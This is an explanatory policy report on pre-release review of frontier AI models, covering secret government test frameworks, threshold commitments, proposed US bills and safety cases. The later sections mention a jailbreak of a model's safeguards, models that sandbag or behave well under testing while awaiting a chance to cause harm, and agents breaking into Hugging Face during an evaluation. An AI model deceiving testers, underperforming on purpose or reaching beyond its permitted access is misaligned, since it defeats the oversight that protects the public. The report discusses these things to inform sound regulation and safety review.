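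The argument for secrecy most specific to the NSA is that it knows things about attackers that outsiders don't. Suppose it has learned that a hostile group can do everything needed to break into a water utility except one step. A test of whether a model can supply that step would measure the danger better than any public benchmark. A civilian laboratory without that intelligence could not have written the test, and publishing it would reveal to the group that someone had been watching it.

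These are good arguments for hiding test content and any intelligence it is based on, but they don't obviously justify keeping secret who conducts the review, how long it takes or what a developer must submit. The Next Web itself makes this point, and says an attacker would learn little from such facts.

### The coalition letter

A group of 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to President Trump on September 9 asking him to release the framework, including its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. They also point out that Congress is writing its own rules for frontier models and needs to know what the administration has already set up.

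The signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen on the left. They don't say whether "standards" includes the threshold at which a model becomes covered. If it does, they are asking for something the executive order treats as classified. If it doesn't, their request is largely compatible with the case for secrecy, and the White House could meet it by redacting a few lines.

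The letter's signatories also argue that sharing a framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories and entrenches the big ones. Reports differ on which companies took part in the discussions. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. Both could be right if a few small firms took part and most did not.

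Open-source laboratories object to being left out of the framework, even though it places no obligations on them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports their worry that customers may come to prefer closed models because these look "government-approved". She also reports the opposite view, that companies trying to catch up with the leaders will benefit from having fewer requirements. Nobody has evidence yet about which effect is larger. Small developers of closed models have a simpler complaint, that they may have to prepare for a review whose terms only their larger competitors have read.

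According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government, including allies, would qualify as a trusted partner.

### Five things to publish or withhold

A dispute about whether "the framework" should be public conflates five questions that need separate answers: whether to publish the test items, the test method, the threshold, the results and the reasons for a decision.

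The case for secrecy is strongest for the individual test tasks and their answers. Publishing them spoils the test and may help attackers. If they are kept secret, an incorrect answer key or a broken simulation can go unnoticed because very few people see it. But a handful of qualified outsiders could catch many such errors, so this risk is a reason to share the tasks and answers with a few reviewers rather than publish them.

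The method covers the kinds of task, the model's tools and computing budget, the number of attempts and the scoring. Publishing all of it would expose gaps in coverage of the kind The Next Web describes, but officials could withhold the list of targets and publish the rest. An attacker gains very little from learning that testers allow 50 million tokens per attempt, since he can use as many as he can afford. If officials keep the method secret, a developer cannot run a comparable test before submitting its model, and outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing.

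Secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold than for the tests. A developer who knows the limit may adjust its model to score just below it, but this is mostly how limits are supposed to work, as with speed limits. It becomes a problem when the test measures the danger badly, so that a model can score 9% against a 10% limit and still take over a bank. A better argument for secrecy is that the threshold may be based on intelligence about what defenders can withstand. Even then, an attacker who knows the limit is 10% but has never seen the test networks learns very little. Secrecy does more harm than this small risk justifies, because it leaves developers unable to plan for the threshold or contest its use, and it would let officials change the number after seeing a score without anyone outside knowing.

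Test results are sensitive for a while. If a report shows that one model is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, criminals could learn which model to try. Publishing it is most dangerous before the developer has improved the safeguards or the hospitals have fixed their networks, so a delay of some months would remove much of the risk. If results stay secret permanently, customers have to rely on the developer's own account, and the public can't see whether officials treated two similar models alike. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), from the Associated Press, contrasts the American center's silence with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison has limits, since crash test results don't help criminals carry out attacks.

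Publishing the reasons for a decision can reveal any of the other four, and may expose a developer's trade secrets. Officials who expect their reasons to be published may also keep them bland. But without reasons, a developer whose launch is blocked cannot tell what to fix, and an overseer cannot tell whether officials judged the model carefully or acted on a grudge. Officials could send the developer a full explanation, with any intelligence removed, and publish a shorter one.

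### Publishing the method and keeping the items

NIST already runs a program that publishes its test methods but keeps the test items secret. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) began in July 2026 with three tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*. In one, models interpret measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons. The others involve images of human genetic data and pictures of public safety emergencies. For each test, NIST publishes the test plan, the number of trials (641, 10,000 and 3,000) and the scoring formula. Developers never see the test data, so they cannot train on it.

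In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that lists each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty. A developer can therefore learn what a test measures, how NIST scores it and how competitors did, without seeing any of the questions.

AITE is a modest precedent. It launched with results from a single model, and participation is voluntary. There is no pass mark, so NIST never has to defend a decision based on a score. None of the three tasks is dangerous, and NIST's *FAQs* say it protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category below classified. NIST also warns against expecting scores on these tasks to carry over to new ones. A hacking review would need stronger protection for its data and results that apply beyond the test, because officials would use them to predict what a model could do to other networks.

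Keeping the test questions secret also depends on who runs the model. If the developer runs it, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and the testers have to trust the developer not to keep them. If the testers run it, the developer has to hand over the model, its most valuable asset. The executive order's framework reportedly puts the model in a secure environment with access logs, which could protect both sides if it is set up well.

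DualChem, the benchmark Scale built with the American center, has come closer to the dangerous material. FedScoop describes it as 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, written by experts and checked by reviewers with doctorates. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best got about 67% right. The models often identified a question's dangerous use and answered it anyway. Scale published all this in October but withheld the questions, so useful findings from a sensitive test can be published without releasing its contents.

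The table compares what each arrangement makes public.

| | Cyber review under the executive order | AITE | DualChem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Secret | Sequestered | Held out |
| Method | Classified | Test plans, metrics and trial counts | Described in outline |
| Threshold | Classified | None | None reported |
| Results | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Public, for each model | Summary figures |
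| Reasons | No duty to publish | No decision to explain | No decision to explain |

The reviewer could also publish test items after retiring them, as exam boards do with old papers. Outsiders could then check whether last year's questions were fair, and developers could see what kind of task to expect. This works well for software flaws, which lose most of their value to attackers once nearly everyone has installed the fix, but not for chemistry, because a route to a nerve agent is just as dangerous ten years later. The reviewer also has to keep writing new items of the same difficulty, or 7% this year will not be comparable to 7% last year.

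### Committing to a threshold in advance

A reviewer can also use a cryptographic commitment to prove that it fixed a threshold before the test, without revealing the threshold until afterwards. The commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the document from the string or to find two documents that give the same string.

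Take the invented rule again: a model passes if the reviewer can be 95% confident that its true rate of complete takeover is below 10%. On March 1 the reviewer writes the rule down in a document *m*, along with the number of networks and attempts, the token limit and the consequence of failing. It then picks a long random number *r* and computes

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is the hash function. With SHA-256, a widely used one, *c* is 64 characters long. The reviewer publishes *c*, the date and the name of the review, and keeps *r* and *m* to itself.

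The random number is needed because thresholds are easy to guess. Without it, an outsider who knew the standard wording could hash the document with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and find the one that matches *c* in under a second.

Testing takes place later in March, and the model succeeds in 14 of 200 attempts, which fails under this rule. The reviewer now gives *r* and *m* to the developer, or publishes them. Anyone who has them can compute the hash and compare it with the string published on March 1. If the two strings match, the reviewer chose the rule before it saw the score. No official could have raised the threshold to 12% afterwards to rescue the model, or lowered it out of dislike for the developer.

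The match doesn't show whether 10% was a sensible limit, whether the testers followed the document (for example, by allowing 50 million tokens per attempt), or whether they reported the score honestly. A dishonest reviewer could publish three commitments, to 5%, 10% and 15%, and later open whichever one gave the result it wanted. A public register with exactly one entry per review would prevent that. The mathematics also cannot force a reviewer to open its commitment, although everyone would see the refusal.

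Reviewers can commit to test items in the same way, with a separate string for each of the 20 simulated networks. Afterwards an auditor picks five networks at random, and the reviewer reveals those five along with the logs of the test. Suppose the reviewer had secretly replaced four of the 20 after publishing the strings. The chance that the auditor's five include at least one replacement is

1 − C(16,5) / C(20,5) = 1 − 4,368 / 15,504 ≈ 72%

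where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With ten networks the chance rises to about 96%, but the auditor has then seen half the test. The check also assumes that the logs are genuine.

A commitment would be most useful across several reviews. If officials cite the same string when they judge Anthropic's model and OpenAI's, they have bound themselves to one rule for both. Someone still has to see the rule and both scores to confirm that officials applied it evenly, and that person needs a security clearance if the threshold must stay secret.

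### Outside reviewers with clearances

Congressional staff, government auditors or independent scientists with security clearances could read the test items, the threshold, the results and the reasons, and open the commitments. They would then publish an unclassified opinion on whether the agency had followed its rule. They could also look for faulty items, which the agency's staff may have stopped noticing.

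Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares AI review with banking in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, arguing that auditors outside a bank need to understand how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports publishing the rules more than it supports publishing the results. American bank supervisors publish their system for rating banks but keep each bank's rating confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run.

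Cleared reviewers have weaknesses of their own. The government grants their clearances and can withdraw them, which gives it some leverage over the reviewers. Few people understand both frontier models and classified threats, and many of those who do have worked for the agencies or the developers. A reviewer who disagrees with the agency may be unable to tell the public why. Still, an outside reviewer who had read the American center's original findings could tell if someone altered or muted them to suit the industry, as critics quoted by the Associated Press fear might happen.

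## The case for mandatory approval under published rules

Mandatory approval requires a developer to show that its model meets published criteria before releasing it. In the United States, a developer may now release a model unless officials find a legal ground for stopping it, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. A published rule would protect the public when a developer is too optimistic about its own product. It would also protect the developer, which could read the rule before training a model and hold officials to it afterwards.

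### Who wants approval, and by what test

In May 2026 more than 60 allies of President Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him for an executive order requiring testing and government approval of dangerous frontier models before release. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter and that about three dozen of the signatories were church leaders. According to Axios, the signatories compare AI with nuclear systems and aviation, and warn about AI-assisted bioweapon design, break-ins to critical infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets. The passages quoted by the two outlets do not specify a test or a score.

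Trump signed Executive Order 14409 within weeks, but it did not grant the request. If Just Security is right, he had no power to grant it without a statute.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which later led the coalition letter about the secret framework, sent Trump a fuller plan on May 11. NIST and CAISI would develop the tests, and a developer would need a "greenlight for release" to qualify for federal contracts. The review would cover at least hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and officials would keep a public catalogue of methods and findings. Staff from an agency in a lawsuit or contract dispute with a developer couldn't review that developer's models, which would have barred Pentagon staff from reviewing Anthropic's models after February. The plan doesn't specify what result earns a greenlight, and a developer that doesn't want federal contracts wouldn't need one.

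Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want something closer to a ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's definition of superintelligence is closer to a testable criterion than anything quoted from the Humans First letter. It includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. A tester could set up both situations and watch what the model does.

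### What the bills require

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. A year later they pressed for a vote, writing, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the draft, a private organisation licensed by the government would audit a frontier developer and judge whether it had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In July they turned that part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the same standard and the licensed auditors.

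| | Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | FRONTIER Act (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, with heavier duties for larger developers |
| Who sets the standard | Nobody yet; the Energy Department must recommend one to Congress within 360 days | Congress sets a general balance of benefit and risk, the Commerce Department writes minimum requirements, and verifiers propose the methods |
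| Evidence required | Whatever the Energy Department requests, including code, training data and the model itself | A report on each new model; from large developers, a safety framework and yearly audit; from the largest, a verifier's assessment at least every six months |
| After a bad result | A report to the developer, with recommendations | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
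| After a refusal to cooperate | No release, and a fine of at least $1 million a day | A fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| Left to the agency | The tests, their timing and a proposal for permanent rules | Minimum requirements, licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial |

The Senate bill has no pass mark. It forbids deployment unless the developer is taking part in the testing program and has handed over the materials that the Energy Department requested. A developer that does both may release a model that did terribly on every test. But the bill also sets no deadline for testing, so an official who disliked a model could delay its release by repeatedly asking for more materials.

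The bill lists what testers should look for, but its definitions would be hard to turn into a pass criterion. The program collects data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". That term covers threats to critical infrastructure, but also a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which no laboratory can test for before release. Its definition of loss of control includes any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Every chatbot sometimes does this, so a rule against it would fail them all.

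Hawley and Blumenthal could reply that they want to measure first and regulate later. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data, and the Energy Department's plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Measuring first is sensible if nobody yet knows where the threshold should be, but it means the bill would prepare for mandatory approval without establishing it.

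Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, a model's risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

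Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits a year and puts the yearly chance that it enables a $100 billion cyberattack at 1%. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, and the model passes easily. If a colleague puts the chance at 25%, the expected loss is $25 billion a year, and the model fails. It is hard to think of a pre-release test that could tell 1% from 25%. The standard also allows a popular model to be more dangerous than an unpopular one, because its benefits are larger, even though the people harmed may not be its customers.

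The verifiers would have to make this judgement in practice. Each applicant for a licence submits its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and an under secretary of commerce must find them adequate. Only the largest developers need a verifier, and they choose and hire their own. The assessments follow a calendar rather than the release schedule, so a developer could release a new model between assessments.

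A developer that receives a bad assessment has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The bill fines developers for breaching duties such as retaining a verifier, giving it access and publishing its report. It doesn't expressly fine them for falling short of the standard, although the under secretary could write rules on when correction is mandatory.

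According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the secretary of commerce could stop a model only by issuing an emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

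Anthropic would have been better off in June under these rules, because Lutnick would have had to put his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order in writing. The bill also requires the secretary to apply any published department methods relevant to the finding and to attach the resulting assessment. Because this duty applies only if the department has published such methods, the department has a reason not to publish any.

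Anthropic has since circulated its own bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, it uses similar figures (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but only a federal judge could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's bill allows release unless the government makes the case for stopping it.

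Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar may go further. In September they were negotiating a bill that would let the government block models judged unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so nobody outside the talks could tell what "unsafe" would mean.

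### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any bill not passed before the next Congress meets on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's bill before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill it describes would give CAISI $100 million a year, which fits the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act.

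Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. On November 19 she published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later she had not released the bill's text (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*).

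Passing such a law would still be difficult. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin supports strong regulation, but he expects that a bill able to survive a veto today would be too diluted to be very useful.

### How a drug gets approved

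People who want mandatory approval for AI often point to medicines, which need Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval in the United States.

A company with a new pill for high blood pressure first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Small trials establish a tolerable dose. Before the large, decisive trials, the company meets FDA staff to settle the endpoint, the result that will count as success, which might be the average fall in blood pressure after 12 weeks compared with a dummy pill. They also discuss how many patients to enrol and which statistical analysis to use. The company can ask for a written agreement on the design. Once the trial has begun, the FDA may depart from that agreement only if the company consents or a substantial scientific problem is discovered.

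The law also requires the company to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. Traditionally that has meant two successful trials, though the law also allows one trial with confirmatory evidence. The FDA judges whether the pill is safe enough by weighing its benefits against its risks. A standard review takes about a year. During that time, FDA staff reanalyse the company's data, inspect some trial sites, and sometimes ask outside experts to debate the drug in public.

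If the FDA approves the pill, it publishes the reviewers' assessments, with trade secrets removed. If it doesn't approve the pill, it sends the company a letter that lists the deficiencies and, where possible, explains how to fix them. The FDA used to keep these letters confidential but began publishing many of them in 2025. The company can supply what is missing, appeal to more senior officials, or request a formal hearing and then challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court.

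Published rules still leave officials some discretion. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after one of its two large trials had missed the agreed endpoint, which was slower mental decline. The agency relied instead on the drug's ability to clear a protein from the brain, although its outside advisers had voted heavily against the evidence for the drug. The rules did not stop officials from changing the endpoint, but the change was public, and so were the objections of the FDA's own statistical reviewer.

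Aircraft certification works similarly. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a certificate covering the design, and the two settle which published airworthiness rules apply, normally those in force on the date of application. If the rules don't cover a feature of the design, the FAA writes special conditions for it, usually after public comment. For large passenger aircraft, FAA guidance puts the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer then shows by analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design complies, and the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. This arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators found that the FAA had not fully understood the flight control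 software involved.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Much of the drug approval procedure could apply to AI models because it doesn't depend on chemistry. Before testing, a government reviewer and a developer could agree in writing on the simulated networks the model would be tested on, the computing budget, and the success rate at which the model would fail the review. A refusal letter could list what the developer has to fix. Officials could also reanalyse the developer's test logs, as the FDA does with trial data, because this would be cheaper than repeating every test.

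The comparison with drug approval is weaker for models that have many uses. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, and the trials show whether it works for that condition. A general-purpose model drafts wills, tutors children and finds flaws in software, and no trial can cover every use. A regulator could test only for a short list of dangers, but approval would then mean only that a model isn't too dangerous in those respects, which is a much weaker assurance than a patient gets about a drug.

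Unlike a pill's active ingredient, models also change after release. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks of launch, at the government's urging. If every change required a new approval, developers would put off security fixes, but if none did, they could get a harmless version approved and then make it dangerous. The FRONTIER Act leaves the Commerce Department to decide which modifications are substantial. Medical device law is a better precedent here than drug law. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan for future changes along with a device. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application.

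The most serious difference is the endpoint. Doctors accept lower blood pressure as a sign that a drug works because decades of trials have linked it to fewer strokes. Nobody has comparable evidence linking a model's success rate at attacking simulated networks to damage in the real world. That damage also depends on attackers, who will change their methods when one fails. A legislature could still write a clear, enforceable 10% limit into law, but nobody would know how many attacks it prevented.

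### Gaming, ageing and cost

Opponents also have practical objections, apart from the question of whether the US Constitution allows prior approval of a model. One is that developers will optimise for the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars sold in the United States between 2009 and 2015. The cars' software detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust during it, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. University researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road with portable instruments.

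Volkswagen's fraud depended on a predictable test. Knowing the limit would not have helped it much if it could not have told when a test was under way. Supporters of approval can therefore reply that a regulator should publish the limit and vary the test. The Senate bill, for example, asks for blind evaluations where feasible and for attacks at least as good as those expected in the real world. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier loses its licence if the models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. That gives verifiers a reason to look beyond the tests that developers have prepared for. They risk little else, though, because the Act makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

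But the more the test varies, the less a developer can tell from the published rule whether its model will pass, and predictability was one of the main reasons for having the rule.

Another objection is that rules become outdated faster than anyone can amend them. Both bills cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that thresholds based on a model's characteristics may soon become obsolete, because much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power it uses when running. The Senate bill lets the Energy Department change the definition only if Congress approves by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the act would not cover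 that model until Congress amended the law.

Supporters can answer that a statute should contain only what changes slowly, and leave the tests to regulations and technical documents. The FRONTIER Act does this for methods. The under secretary must review the rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year and must revoke a verifier's licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. This is a good answer for test methods but not for the computing threshold, which is in the statute. The act's balance of benefits against risks will hardly go out of date, mainly because it is so general. A rule that named 20 networks and a 10% limit would be out of date much sooner, but a developer could check a model against it.

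The last objection is that compliance costs favour large firms, which can spread them over more customers. The usual reply is to exempt smaller firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes reviewing only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power for training frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and companies that large can afford one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts roughly five such companies.

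The Senate bill has no such exemption. It covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the computing threshold, so a startup that adapts a large open model for hospitals would have the same duties as the company that built it. Both would also face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day, which would be a nuisance to the large company but would bankrupt the startup within weeks.

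## The case for safety cases judged by a reviewer

A published rule has to name its tests in advance, and nobody can list tests for everything a general-purpose model might do. Some people would therefore let the developer choose the tests and require it to argue, for each release, that the model is acceptably safe, with a reviewer judging the argument. Suppose two developers each have a model that seizes control of 12% of the simulated networks. One plans to offer its model to 50 hospitals under contract and log every session, while the other plans to let anyone download its model. A rule with a 10% limit would fail both models, but a reviewer could accept the first developer's argument and reject the second's.

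A safety case is the developer's written argument that its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the system.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help a novice break into a water utility". No single test supports a claim that broad, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check. Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, including test results, expert opinion and development records.

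The arguments are the inferences that connect the evidence to the claims. In a decomposition, the developer splits a claim into parts, for example by listing the ways a novice might attack the utility and arguing that the model helps with none of them. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim about the utility with a claim about something similar, such as a set of hacking exercises. The developer has to state the assumption behind each inference, such as that the list of attacks is complete or that the exercises resemble a real attack on the utility.

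A defeater is a reason that would undercut a step in the safety case. Suppose a model solved 5% of the exercises, but the testers stopped every attempt after ten minutes. The score is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model is weak. Developers are supposed to include the defeaters they know about in the case, along with their answers to them.

Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was a possible defeater, but Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about whether it refuted any claim. No published safety case specified which claim about the safeguards the release depended on. A narrow jailbreak would not refute the claim that no jailbreak could unlock a wide range of attacks, but a single demonstration would refute the claim that the safeguards would block all help with exploits.

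### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types. It compares the model to a robber, and the arguments to reasons the robber won't steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with all its restrictions removed. A team of testers works out how someone could use the model to do great harm, then designs safer stand-in tasks that the model would have to be able to do before it could cause that harm. If the model fails these tasks even after training on examples of how to do them, the developer concludes that it couldn't cause the harm either. The developer also has to argue that the model won't learn the missing skills after release, and that the testers are about as inventive as the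 people who will misuse the model.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm if unrestricted, but claims that external measures, such as monitoring and limits on access, prevent this. Testers then look for ways around those measures.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. Testers can observe good behavior only in the situations they try, and users will try many others. A model might also behave well during testing because it is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably take fundamental advances in research.

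In the last type, deference, a developer would rely on the judgement of an AI adviser that had already proved at least as reliable as human experts. In the diamond analogy, the owner believes the head of a security company who says that the diamond is safe. Someone would first have to show that the adviser was trustworthy, so deference has the same difficulties as the third type.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types in this order as models improved. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but hardly usable for very capable models, because a model that could do half of a rich country's intellectual work could probably also do some of the dangerous things on the testers' list. The first move has already happened in cybersecurity, where Anthropic defended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with control arguments rather than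 by claiming they were bad at hacking. It relied on safeguards for the public version and on vetted users for the other. An inability case is still the easiest type to follow, and developers can use it for smaller models and other dangers.

### A small inability case

Goemans and colleagues, several of whom worked at UK AISI, wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The safety case below follows its structure, but the model and the numbers are invented. A developer wants to release a small model to the public. The developer's main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because it can't help a technical non-expert attack a water utility as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

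The developer uses 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Using only web search, non-experts solve 6 on average and apprentices solve 20. The developer decides that the model passes if non-experts who use it solve fewer than 15, and they solve 9.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts attacking utilities are the right people to worry about | A list of attackers, methods and targets, checked by outside experts | Intelligence agencies know of a method that isn't on the list |
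| The exercises predict success against a real utility | Experts compare the exercises with past break-ins | The developer picked exercises its model does badly on |
| A score below 15 means no dangerous help | Scores of people working without the model | Paid volunteers gave up sooner than criminals would |
| Non-experts with the model score 9 | Test logs, reviewed independently | Mistakes in running or marking the exercises |
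| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | A better tool appears after release, or the model underperformed on purpose |
| The developer will notice and stop new kinds of attack | A monitoring plan and an emergency procedure | Harm spreads faster than the developer reacts, or it is reluctant to withdraw a product that makes money |

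A reviewer could accept the score of 9 and still reject the case. The second row is an obvious place to start, because a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to choose exercises that its model fails. The reviewer could ask for ten more exercises written by someone else. If non-experts using the model solved eight, the developer would have to explain why the original 40 were a better guide.

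The first row has a weakness that is harder to test. Under the template, developers should examine at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But a model's answers may be useful only to experts. Non-experts would then gain nothing, while a skilled criminal could break into three times as many networks in a week. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs extending to cover larger and more frequent attacks. A reviewer who cares about skilled criminals should reject the small case, or at least ask for a second one.

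In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought then-current models were very unlikely to be capable of underperforming on purpose, the possibility listed in the fifth row. OpenAI now wants its training teams to track whether models recognize that they are being tested and change their behavior. A reviewer today could reasonably reject a safety case that merely assumed a model was not underperforming on purpose.

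Some defeaters matter only to certain cases. For example, a hostile state might have a private collection of software flaws that it could use to train the model further. This would undercut a claim about states but not one about non-experts, who have no such collection.

The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities instead. The results are sobering. Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident in each of the six claims and, for simplicity, treats them as independent. The probability that all six hold is

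0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

so there is about a one in four chance that at least one step fails. A failed step doesn't make the model dangerous, but the case no longer shows that it is safe. To be 99.9% sure of the whole chain, the reviewer would need to be about 99.98% sure of each claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about how quickly volunteers give up.

The template also takes the acceptable level of risk as given. Goemans and colleagues call choosing that level a normative exercise beyond their scope. They state the main claim in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a model against a numerical limit on risk. A safety case can justify the property measured, the test and the elicitation conditions better than a bare score can, but the reviewer or some other source still has to supply the threshold.

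### Drafts and finished cases

Most published safety cases for frontier models are sketches. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes one and warns that a case like it might not be sound or sufficient, even for near-term systems. UK AISI staff co-wrote several more in 2025, but the institute doesn't appear to have published a completed case for a model that a developer then released.

Anthropic came fairly close to a reviewed safety case in October 2025, with a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning. The exchange showed that an outside reviewer can usefully criticize such an argument, but it came five months after Opus 4 went on sale.

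OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, has since proposed a similar requirement at a much earlier stage. It says structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards the successful attempts. The proposal requires documentation rather than full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

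Starting the review during training makes sense, because a model can do harm before release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A review that began when the developer was ready to launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

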